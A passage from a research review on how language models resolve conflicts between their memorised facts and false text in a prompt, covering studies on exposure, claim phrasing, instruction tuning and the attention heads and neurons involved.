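An explicit instruction doesn't always work as cleanly as it did for Claude. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) first identified each model's beliefs by asking the same question in several wordings. They kept a question only if the model always chose one answer and rejected the alternative. They then paired each remaining question with a passage that agreed with the model, one that gave a plausible contrary answer and one that gave an absurd answer. If a model believes that ejected boulders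 carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contrary passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one might attribute them to an alien dance party.

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller models with public weights. The models had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from their own knowledge, or report both views. In another task, they received two conflicting passages and no instruction about which source to prefer. Contradictions had little effect on copying but lowered scores on the tasks that required knowledge.

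When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% with one that absurdly contradicted it. Its knowledge also interfered when it had to answer from the passage alone, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with what it knew.

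GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company, did much better at both tasks in *Three Regimes*. A difference in the texts may explain this. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, each supported by a genuine passage. GPT-5.2 may have had good reason to move towards the other answer, though the task counted this as an error. Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, by contrast, had no supporting argument or source, and the prompt warned of errors. The content of the text can evidently still matter when the request is explicit.

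Repeating a passage can influence a model as much as adding an explanation to it. Sun and colleagues compared plausible passages that included an explanation with passages they had repeated to the same length. On questions that the model had to answer from the passage, repetition helped at least as much as the explanation. It also caused one-sided answers. When the model was supposed to discuss two conflicting passages, repeating the contrary one raised the share of errors that gave only that passage's answer from 23% to 48%.

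Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar effect on controversial yes-no questions. When all the documents opposed a model's initial answer, paraphrases of one document reversed that answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. Under Bayes' rule, a paraphrase of something already in the prompt should add almost no evidence. However, when paraphrases did reverse an answer, it took more of them on average than it took distinct documents. The questions were about matters such as whether nuclear power is renewable, so the result may not apply to facts about films.

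### How the claim is phrased

Users also phrase false claims in different ways. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) took about 3,460 facts from PopQA and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways. For example, "The capital of France is London" becomes a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), a guess ("might be London") or a report of what somebody's professor believes. They gave the roughly 66,000 resulting statements to 18 Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

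The test covers only facts that a model already got right. For example, it had to answer yes when asked whether Paris is the capital of France and no when asked about London. A model counted as following the false claim only if it then reversed both answers. Requiring both answers excludes models that say yes to everything, but it also excludes many of the obscure facts for which memory is weakest.

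Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority were significantly more persuasive than a random ordering would predict, while guesses were less persuasive. The July 2026 preprint of the study uses ten templates for each type of phrasing and drops two models that knew too few of the facts. It confirms these results and adds others, including that child-directed speech ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") is persuasive. The tests compare the rank of each phrasing across models, so they show which phrasings tend to work better, but not how many overrides each adds.

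A model can answer in line with a claim without accepting it. The preprint also ranks suppositions among the more persuasive phrasings. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, "yes" may be the right reply within the supposition, because the phrasing has changed what the request means. The scoring still counts that reply as an override.

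Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones, while Qwen3 models followed them at high rates at most sizes. Neither this study nor *Task Matters* compares popular with obscure entities in its main results, so the two studies show how much the text and the request matter but not whether an entity's popularity changes their effect.

### Real documents

All these experiments rely on constructed conflicts, usually made by contradicting an answer that the model had right. A search system, by contrast, is supposed to correct answers that the model has wrong. Kortukov and colleagues tested this second situation with six existing question sets that pair each question with a real document containing the answer. They selected the questions that a model answered incorrectly from memory, then removed those whose documents didn't contradict its answer.

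Across the six sets, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters gave the document's answer in an average of 77.0% of cases, its old wrong answer in 1.6% and some other wrong answer in 21.3%. The larger Mixtral model had nearly the same averages and kept its old answer in at most 6.2% of cases on any set. Both models' rates of keeping the old answer are far below those that Kortukov and colleagues cite for Longpre's swapped names. Most of the errors were other wrong answers, which suggests that the models had trouble reading the document.

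The results don't show that models would give up correct answers as easily. Every remembered answer in the test was wrong, and ClashEval found that models follow documents more often when their remembered answer is wrong. The prompt also largely settled which source the models should use, because it asked for an answer taken directly from the context. Kortukov and colleagues had picked this prompt because it gave the highest accuracy with documents.

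The few failures were more common when the document also mentioned the model's original answer. Asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, one model answered Beyoncé from memory. It kept that answer when given a document that named Coldplay as the headline act but also mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. When Llama-2 kept its original answer, that answer appeared somewhere in the document in 33% to 88% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% across all the conflicts.

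Kortukov and colleagues tested whether the name itself made the difference by adding the words "Unrelated text" and then the old answer after the document. This raised the share of old answers that Llama-2 kept from 1.4% to 12.5% on Natural Questions, and from 0.4% to 12.0% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Nothing in the prompt committed the model to the name or indicated that it was relevant.

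This casts doubt on Jeripity Venkata's reading of the conversations, where the prompt also contains the model's earlier answer. Some of the model's resistance may come from seeing the name again rather than from having committed to it. But repetition alone wouldn't explain the popularity gap, because the prompt repeats the answers about obscure and famous films alike. Either the repeated name has more effect when memory supports it, or the answers about famous films differ in some other way, such as being less hedged.

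### When popularity still matters

The exposure view and the third view are compatible if memory, text and request all contribute to the same sum. Let m be the weight of memory in favour of the remembered answer and w the combined weight of the text and the request in favour of the other one, both in nats. The probability of an override is then

P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^(m − w))

Take a weak memory worth 1 nat and a strong one worth 4. The values of w here are as invented as those of m:

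| Toy sum | Text alone (w = 8) | Earlier answer in the prompt (w = 3) | Told to use memory (w = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak memory | 99.9% | 88% | 5% |
| Strong memory | 98% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Difference | 2 points | 61 points | 5 points |

The difference in memory is 3 nats in every column, but it produces a large difference in overrides only when neither side has an overwhelming advantage.

The rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 roughly follow this pattern. Popularity hardly matters when the text appears alone, matters a good deal when the model's answer is in the conversation, and matters less when the prompt tells the model to ignore the text. Llama follows the text less readily, and its rate falls as popularity rises in every prompt except the one that restricts it to the document. DeepSeek fits the pattern less well. With the reminder, it followed the false sentence only about 80% of the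 time, which should be low enough for a popularity effect to show, but the gap was just 5 points.

On this account, memory may still have influence when the override rate is near 100%, because the text could outweigh weak and strong memories alike.

Popularity should therefore matter little when a user asks a model to summarise a document or answer strictly from it, and more when a user disputes an answer the model has just given. It should also matter when a text is doubtful enough that the model is about as likely to rely on its memory as on the text. In ClashEval, for example, closed-book probabilities had more effect when the prompt encouraged the model to use its judgement.

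Among the studies here, only *Three Regimes* compares popularity groups across different requests. It can't establish that the gap comes from how often a film's director appears in the training data, because the dates, casts and sequels of famous films are also better known, and any of these can reveal that a director's name is false. Separating these explanations requires changing how often a fact appears in the training data while keeping everything else about it the same.

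## Experiments that vary exposure or familiarity directly

Popular entities also differ from obscure ones in age, type and how consistently people describe them. *The Dark Knight*, for example, came out 33 years after *Supercock*. Comparing thousands of films doesn't remove such differences, and a regression can control only for those that researchers have measured.

Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem for recall by deleting documents and retraining a model, but they didn't test whether context could override the retrained model's answers more easily. A comparable test of overrides must also use prompts that contradict the facts being tested.

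### An early experiment with handwritten characters

The idea that training data distribution affects how a model uses context predates most work on factual conflicts. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on images of 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a numerical label. Each input contained eight labelled characters followed by a ninth whose label the network had to predict. The network could use the label it had learned earlier in training or, if the same character was among the eight, copy the label from the input.

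When all characters were equally common, the networks learned either to copy labels or to remember them, but not both. The researchers then made the frequency of the r-th most common character proportional to r^(−α), so that all characters are equally common when α is 0 and frequencies follow Zipf's law when α is 1. With α at about 1, the same network could copy labels for characters it had never seen and remember labels for the ten most common ones. The networks never remembered labels for the rare characters at any α. Skewed exposure can therefore preserve both abilities, but the tests weren't designed to show which label a network uses when the copied and remembered ones disagree.

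### Fifty thousand invented people

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025, revised April 2026) set parametric and in-context knowledge against each other. They trained an eight-layer language model from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. A program wrote six versions of every biography. The model trained on five of them, and the researchers kept the sixth to use as context. The questions were unfinished sentences worded differently from all six versions, so the model couldn't answer them by reciting a sentence from its training text.

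Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model in three ways, using questions about 200 people. In the first test, the model had to give a person's details without context. In the second, it answered questions about a person who wasn't in the training text, after reading a passage that described that person and two others. In the third, the researchers created conflicts by giving the model a biography with random false details about a person from the training text. The third test included people whose details the model hadn't yet learned, so its result isn't exactly a context-following rate.

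The first version of the training text described each person once per document. Models trained on it could recall the details but never learned to use a passage in the prompt. In the second version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. When a model predicts a birth city in the second paragraph about someone, it can find the city in the first. Models trained on this version learned to use context and later to recall the details.

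When the context conflicted with what they had learned, however, the models consistently followed the false biography, even though they gave the correct details an average probability of 0.998 without context. A strong prior is therefore not enough to make a model resist false context. Nothing in this training text had trained the models to discount what a document had already stated.

### One per cent of errors

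Kim and colleagues then replaced 1% of the details in each document's first paragraph with random wrong ones and left the later paragraphs correct. At first the model still followed the context when it conflicted with memory, but as its recall improved, it came to favor memory. They suggest that the errors limit how reliable copying from the context can be, and that the model switches once its memory is more accurate than copying.

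A short calculation shows how such a small error rate could matter. Suppose memory is wrong 0.3% of the time, the text is wrong 1% of the time, and wrong answers are random. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of memory are

(0.997 × 0.01) / (0.003 × 0.99) ≈ 3.4 to 1

If memory is wrong 40% of the time, the same formula gives odds of about 66 to 1 in favour of the text. If the text is never wrong, the model should follow it even when its memory is excellent. In the earlier toy calculation, the weight of the text was given, but here the model can learn it from how often documents contradict themselves.

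The errors had a cost. As the model relied more on memory, it became worse at using passages about people it had never seen, although it had no memory of them to fall back on. The researchers suspect that it gradually lost a skill it no longer needed, because by then it knew everyone in its training text. They tested this by making some people much more common than others, according to Zipf's law. The table shows how often the fully trained models answered correctly from a passage about an unseen person:

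| Errors in first paragraphs | Everyone equally common | Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When the frequency of people in the training data follows Zipf's law, the model keeps encountering people whose details it hasn't memorized well enough to predict, so using the first paragraph continues to help. The skew has to be moderate, though. At an α of 0.5, the ability to use context still faded, and at 2, most people appeared so rarely that the model never learned to recall their details.

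### Frequent people, rare people and the need for errors

Under Zipf's law with 50,000 people, the most frequent 5% account for about 74% of all mentions and the rarest 5% for less than 0.5%. With a 1% error rate in the text, the model came to answer from memory rather than from a false biography for the most frequent 5%, but it kept following false biographies of the rarest 5% until the end of training. The people and their details were random, so frequent people weren't older, more consistently described or easier to guess. This is the best evidence that exposure itself can make a model rely on memory over context.

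The effect depended on errors in the training documents. When the frequency of people followed Zipf's law and the documents had no errors, the model kept its memory of frequent people in only 19.5% of conflicts and followed the text in 69.5%. With a 1% error rate, it kept its memory in 97.0% and followed the text in 1.75%. Without errors, the preference for memory was also low overall at every level of confidence. The exposure view therefore holds only if the model has also learned from its training text that documents can be wrong. Real web text probably meets this condition, since it contains many mistakes.

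A model may follow the context even when it has the correct answer in memory. For the rarest people, the model recalled details correctly without context more often than it kept to them when a false biography contradicted them, so it sometimes followed the biography when it could have answered correctly. By the calculation above, this can be a sensible policy. A memory that is right 60% of the time is useful when there is no other source, but the model will be right more often if it follows a kind of text that is right 99% of the time.

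If competing memories determine whether a model follows its context, as one view holds, inconsistent training text should make a fact easier to override. Here inconsistency made facts harder to override, but it was a different kind of inconsistency. Kim and colleagues scattered random errors across everyone's biographies, which taught the model something about documents in general. They didn't give one person two frequently repeated birthplaces, as training text might give a football club two coaches.

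The experiment doesn't show how many mentions a real model needs before it resists. In versions where everyone was equally common, doubling the number of people to 100,000 kept the model from developing reliable recall. How many mentions make a person "frequent" therefore depends on the model's size and what else it has to learn, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's work on storage.

### When rare rules are harder to give up

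A second controlled experiment has a result that points the other way. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on nine million written records of a puzzle game. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs another tool, such as a hammer. A failed attempt looks the same in both cases. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures is

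0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

which gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The program that played the recorded games switched tools with exactly these probabilities.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues included each rule, such as "keys open chests", in 90,000, 9,000 or 900 games. Models learned the program's behaviour almost perfectly for common rules, switching with a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. For rules that appeared in only 900 games, the probability of switching rose less with each failure. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the experiment with handwritten characters suggested that a model would stick more to what it had seen often.

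This is probably because the models had to learn from the games both the rule and how much a failure should count against it, and with few games they learned neither well. The earlier toy sum subtracted the same 3 nats from a weak memory and a strong one, but this experiment suggests that evidence about a rare entity can itself have less weight. However, the evidence here was the player's own failures, not a sentence stating another answer. A model can copy "David Nutter" from a prompt without having learned how reliable such sentences are for obscure films. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, but it is a reason not to generalise to all kinds of evidence.

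### Models trained on real text

To test whether real training follows the same course, Kim and colleagues used copies of Pythia saved at different stages of pretraining. They asked each copy for the capitals of real countries, with and without false capitals in the prompt, and of 100 invented countries described only in the prompt. Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters learned to use the prompt first. It followed false capitals early in training, then relied more on its memory as its recall improved. Every size from 70 million parameters upwards showed the same shift, and the larger models ended up relying more on memory. Olmo-7B, another model with public training text, developed similarly.

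These tests reproduce the order of events but don't test exposure. They don't compare common countries with rare ones, and a later copy of a model differs from an earlier one in everything it has learned, not just in how often it has seen a particular country.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared countries using 31 models and about 47,000 prompts that each stated a false capital. In 17 of the models, answers from memory were clearly more common for countries whose names appear often in general text. The relationship disappeared in Qwen3-14B and in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. Either models trained on enough text learn even the less common countries so firmly that frequency stops mattering, or general word frequencies are a poor guide to Qwen3's training text. The first explanation is plausible because few countries are obscure. Even Luxembourg has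 millions of mentions in OLMo-2's training text, so a test on countries covers only the upper end of the frequency range, and a gap could remain among rarer entities.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) cover more of the range with much better counts. They trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia and recorded which entities appear in each piece of the text. Their software also recognises indirect mentions. For example, it links "the team" in an article on the quarterback Josh Allen to the Buffalo Bills, and it distinguishes "Buffalo" the team from "Buffalo" the city.

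On PopQA, the number of text pieces that mention both the subject and the answer tracked the models' accuracy better than Wikipedia page views or separate counts of either entity. This confirms, with cleaner data, that page views are a second-best measure. Still, frequency didn't fully explain what the models learned. Between training checkpoints, the billion-parameter model learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. On very frequent facts, the model was more accurate when a larger share of the text named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions.

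Gottesman and colleagues then tested how often a false statement would override the same models' answers. They placed the statement before an unfinished sentence, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and counted how often the model continued with the false answer. They chose false answers that appeared with the subject in the training text. The models adopted the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together, as the exposure view predicts. After about one pass through Wikipedia in training, they adopted it much less often for strongly associated pairs.

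Two further results concern competing memories. The models adopted a false answer less readily when it had often appeared with the subject. This is unexpected if familiar wrong answers are easier to promote, but France and Rome, for example, may appear together because of wars and treaties, and a model that has learned those connections could be less likely to accept Rome as France's capital. The second result fits the competition view better. After training, false statements more easily changed answers that had switched between right and wrong during training. This switching may reflect competing memories, but it could equally mean that the model had barely learned the fact.

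*LMEnt* measures exposure far better than page views do, but it doesn't control how often the model sees each fact. Pairs that rarely appear together in Wikipedia still differ from the others in type and age. The test also included any question that at least one saved copy of the model had answered correctly, so the final model may not have known some of the facts it seemed to give up. A more decisive experiment would insert invented facts into a larger model's training data at different rates and contradict them afterwards. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows that the first step is feasible, though it tested only recall. While a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 was being trained, an algorithm adjusted how many paraphrases of invented texts the model saw, to find out how many it needed to learn them.

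### The same exposure after further training

Instruction tuning doesn't change the text a model was pretrained on, so any difference in overrides before and after tuning must come from something other than exposure in pretraining. Kim and colleagues compared Pythia-6.9B and Olmo-7B with versions tuned on Tulu, a public set of instructions and responses. Pythia answered with the capital it had memorized in 86.8% of conflicts before tuning and 18.3% after. Olmo's rate fell from 55.1% to 21.4%.

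This might suggest that instruction tuning generally makes models follow the text. Other models moved in the opposite direction. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, contradicted facts about athletes, capitals, company headquarters and official languages, either in one sentence or in a short passage with supporting details. Putting the two papers together gives this picture:

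| Model and type of false text | Followed the text before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, capitals | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| Olmo-7B, capitals | 38.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, one sentence | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, one sentence | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, one sentence | 87.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, passage | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, passage | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, passage | 99.7% | 99.2% |

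Tuning made the last three models much more resistant to a single false sentence, but it barely protected two of them against a detailed passage. Some of the resistance came from giving neither answer. Gemma did this on none of the 870 one-sentence prompts before tuning and on 48 of them afterwards.

The type of fact can't explain the disagreement between the papers. On capitals alone, Fouilhé and colleagues found that tuning raised the share of answers from memory by 41.4 percentage points in one version of Ministral-3, but lowered it by 13.8 points in another, which its developer had trained to reason, and by 10.0 points in Qwen3. In their study of phrasing, Du, Kümpel and colleagues found that untuned models were generally at least as easy to persuade as tuned ones, with Qwen3-8B as the main exception.

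The content of the tuning data may better explain why instruction tuning can make models rely less on context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three sets of tuning data and found few instructions that require the model to use text supplied by the user. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues showing that training on questions a model can already answer from memory strengthens its reliance on memory. Training on many questions about supplied documents should have the opposite effect.

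Kim and colleagues tested a version of this in their invented world by training already trained models for another 500 steps on biographies of 1,000 people. A model that had learned to discount context followed it more often after training on error-free documents. A model that had always followed context began to favor facts it recalled with high confidence after training on documents with errors, and more errors strengthened this effect. Both changes can therefore occur without changing how often the model saw each fact in pretraining.

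Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues applied it to their puzzle models. For a rule that changed in 5% of games, trying the key again was the better choice after one failure, and switching was better after two. The training lowered the probability of switching from 22% to 10% after one failure and raised it from 56% to 77% after two. However, when the original games had shown the switch in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and the models became even less likely to do so. Reward can favour either memory or new evidence, but it can entrench memory if the model almost never tries the alternative.

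A link between exposure and overrides in an untuned model may therefore shrink or disappear in the version people use.

### Reading about unfamiliar things

So far, "following the text" has meant giving the one answer it states. Most documents require more work, and a model that accepts a document about an unfamiliar entity could still misread it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme. They created ten fictitious versions of each, with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the replacements coherent, so that casualties still added up to the stated total and events stayed in order. Each document had 12 questions, for a total of 1,200 on real documents and 12,000 on fictitious ones.

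Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, answered both sets. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine were significantly less accurate on the fictitious documents, with drops of 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. Accuracy also fell for every model on questions that only required finding an answer stated in the text, and the drop was significant for six of them.

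The models rarely made these mistakes by falling back on the real facts. They gave the answer from the real document in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the reasoning questions they got wrong on fictitious documents. By the usual measure, memory rarely overrode the text, but the models still misread the text more often when they didn't know its subject.

One possible explanation is that the real documents agree with the model's memory, so a model that loses track of the text can still answer correctly from memory, which it can't do with a fictitious document. Consistent with this, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on questions whose answers stayed the same after the replacements. If unfamiliar names simply made a document hard to read, accuracy on these questions should have fallen too, unless they were easier to begin with.

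As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the names and numbers in documents with fictitious ones, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious and then partly recovered. A half-altered article on the Apollo programme is still about a subject the model knows but contradicts much of what it has learned, whereas a wholly fictitious article creates no such conflict.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't close the gap between real and fictitious documents. The version of OLMo-3 that reasons step by step was more accurate than the version that doesn't, by 15.0 points on real documents but only 12.6 points on fictitious ones.

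*MemoReason* varies familiarity at test time rather than exposure during training. Like the susceptibility experiments, it includes invented subjects but doesn't compare common real ones with rare real ones. Its results complicate the usual advice to give a model a document about a subject it doesn't know. The model will probably defer to the document, but it is also somewhat more likely to get it wrong.

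## What happens inside the network when memory and text disagree

When a model follows the false sentence about *Supercock*, its memory may have supplied almost nothing that conflicts with the text, or it may have supplied Trikonis but had less influence than the text. The model gives the same answer in both cases. If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can record what each part of the network computes, and they can change those values to see whether the answer changes. Changing the values gives better evidence than recording them, because a part can contain information that the rest of the network never uses.

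### From the question to the answer

A prompt might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask what the capital of Poland is. The self-attention in each layer consists of several *attention heads*, each with its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it draws on and what it takes from them. *Feed-forward layers* then process each token's representation separately. The attention heads and feed-forward layers both add their output to the representation, so it is a running total.

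In the early layers, attention heads combine information from a name's tokens at the last one, so the representation at "Knight" comes to stand for *The Dark Knight*. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues located this step in two Gemma 2 models by copying representations from a run on a known entity into a run on an unknown one. Feed-forward layers then add information associated with the name. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes these layers as a key-value memory, in which a pattern such as "Poland" triggers the addition of related facts.

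In later layers, other heads take the relevant attribute from the entity's representation and add it at the end of the prompt, where the network predicts the next token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found that the weights of these heads often contain links between subjects and attributes. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one head that can produce a country's capital from the initial representation of the country's name, before any layer has added to that representation.

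Meanwhile, copying heads find an earlier place where the same words occurred and promote whatever came next, which here is "London". This is called *induction*.

At the end, the network converts the running total into one number per token, the token's *logit*. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities. The difference between two logits is therefore the log-odds between two answers, the quantity in the earlier toy sums. With invented numbers, the contributions might look like this:

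| Contribution to the logit | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that promote any capital city | 2 | 2 |
| Heads that extract Poland's capital | 3 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1 | 0 |
| Heads that copy from the text | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |

London leads by 1 nat, so it is 2.7 times as probable as Warsaw. If the extracting heads contributed 5 to Warsaw instead of 3, Warsaw would lead by the same margin. On the exposure view, frequent mentions of Poland and Warsaw should raise the contributions in the Warsaw column.

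Real networks do add up separate contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* identified four mechanisms that promote a remembered answer, any of which may be too weak to produce that answer alone. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues treat a conflict as a competition between recall and copying and trace which one dominates. The table doesn't show that later parts of the network compute their contributions from the running total, so changing one row can change the rows below it.

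### False capitals and a single head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, connected this account to counts from the training text. They paired each country with the capitals of the others, making 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland, and ran these through GPT-2 and through Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They also searched the 210 million documents of the Pile for each country and city.

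The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often the models named its real capital instead of the false one in the text. As model size increased, this preference for the real capital grew, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones. The exposure view predicts this pattern. But Yu and colleagues counted the real capital as the memorised answer without checking that the model could give it when no context was supplied. Where Pythia had never learned a territory's capital, it had no memory to override, so part of the trend only reflects the link between exposure and recall.

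The frequency of the false city mattered too. Models adopted a common city such as Beijing less readily than a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, whatever country the question was about. Perhaps a model that has firmly learned that Beijing is China's capital is less likely to accept it as Poland's.

Yu and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by calculating how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b added to the logits of the real capital and the false one given in the text. One head in layer 15, which they called a memory head, consistently favoured the real capital. Another in layer 19 favoured the false one. They then multiplied each head's output by various factors while the model answered.

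The unmodified model named the city in the text in 26% of cases and the real capital in 43%. When the researchers multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, the figures became 86.2% and 4%. Because the factor is negative, the head's output counted against the real capital, which goes further than switching the head off. In the invented table, the same factor would turn a contribution of 3 into −2.1.

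Other changes had much smaller effects. Strengthening the context head raised the share of answers taken from the text by about 12 points, and strengthening the memory head raised the share that gave the real capital only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that promoting a memory may require changing the feed-forward layers as well, since these store much of what the model learned.

Reversing the memory head also removed the effect of frequency. The model followed the text about equally often for common and rare countries, and for common and rare cities. Strengthening the context head left both frequency effects in place. This suggests that frequent mentions protect an answer through what the memory head contributes. But the reversal was so strong that the model hardly ever gave the real capital, so frequency had little room to make a difference. A better test would be to weaken the memory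 head in small steps and measure the frequency effect at each one.

The words the memory head promotes most strongly are largely geographical, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, a set of facts from many fields, so the head doesn't represent truth in general. In one CounterFact example, the model reads that Google developed the Apple A5 chip and then has to say who created it. Changing the heads on such prompts made the model give fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the text, and more invalid ones. If Pythia has a memory head for film directors, it is probably a different one.

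### Heads that serve both sources

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* extended the idea of memory heads and context heads to several relations. Removing selected heads increased models' use of memory by 44.0% or their use of context by 38.5%. If each head always favoured the same source, a developer could raise or lower a model's reliance on documents.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can favour different sources in different prompts. They gave a Gemma model questions about capitals, preceded by nothing, by one false sentence or by a coherent false passage. They looked at the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the text's answer after a single sentence. For two of the four, removal had the opposite effect after a passage. Removing one of them raised the probability of the text's answer by 13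 points in the first case and lowered it by 17 in the second. (The paper calls these context heads, although a head whose removal helps the text would more naturally be a memory head.)

Removing almost any whole layer similarly made the remembered answer less probable when there was no false passage and more probable when there was one. The increase was partly inevitable, since the remembered answer had a probability of only 0.03 after a false passage, and most damage to the network could only raise that probability. The reversals in single heads are better evidence because the probabilities there moved substantially in both directions.

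Removing heads also had effects that didn't simply add up. After a false passage, removing the head with the largest effect raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing earlier heads changes the input to later ones, which changes their contributions. Fouilhé and colleagues take these results to mean that Yu and colleagues' division of heads doesn't generalise well.

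To avoid the interference, Li and colleagues run the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few heads that helped in every kind of prompt, and the second adds or subtracts multiples of the saved outputs. They chose the heads using four examples about capitals and then tested six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and the authors of books. The table shows how often Gemma gave the correct answer on average:

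| Gemma | No false text | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Told to answer from memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Run twice with saved outputs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The unchanged model almost never gave the right answer after a false passage, but the intervention restored nearly all the answers the model could give without the passage. Memories can therefore remain recoverable even when the override rate is near 100%. The false passage had outweighed the restored memories or kept them from reaching the output.

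Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head could come to serve both sources. They consider a two-layer network that has to recall facts about subjects and to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a word. In a simplified version, ordinary training gives the second layer's head both abilities. When a prompt calls for both, the network recalls the fact if

e^C₂ · C₄ > e^C₁ · C₃

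and copies otherwise. C₂ sets how much attention the head pays to the subject and C₄ how strongly it then promotes the fact, while C₁ and C₃ do the same for the copied word. If C₃ and C₄ are both 1 and C₁ is 2, for example, a C₂ of 3 leads to recall (20.1 against 7.4), and a C₂ of 1 leads to copying (2.7 against 7.4).

The paper says this agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding about frequent facts, but the agreement is loose. The model uses the same constants for every fact, so it can't explain why text should override a rare fact more easily than a common one. Li and colleagues say the constants should vary between examples in practice, but they don't derive how the constants would depend on exposure.

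### Neurons that restrain copying

Most of this work concerns attention heads. *Where Knowledge Collides*, for instance, changed only heads and lists the omission of feed-forward layers as a limitation. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) instead studied *entropy neurons*, units in the last feed-forward layer that change how spread out the probabilities are but have much less effect on their order. If two answers have logits of 4 and 2, halving both logits reduces the odds in favor of the first answer from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1 without changing which one leads.

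Earlier work had suggested that entropy neurons restrain copying. To test this, the researchers used repetitive prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and held the neurons at their average activity. In Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, doing this to 12 entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than doing it to about 99 of 100 random sets of 12 neurons.

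The effect is real but tiny. Only 0.4% of answers from memory switched to the text, compared with an average of 0.2% for the random sets. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% switched to the text, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. That difference is larger, but those answers hadn't come from the memory in question, so it is weak evidence of how the network weighs memory against text. The effect also stood out less from random sets in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in the balance between memory and context. The role is statistically significant, but too small to explain the large differences in override rates between prompts.

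### A signal for familiar entities

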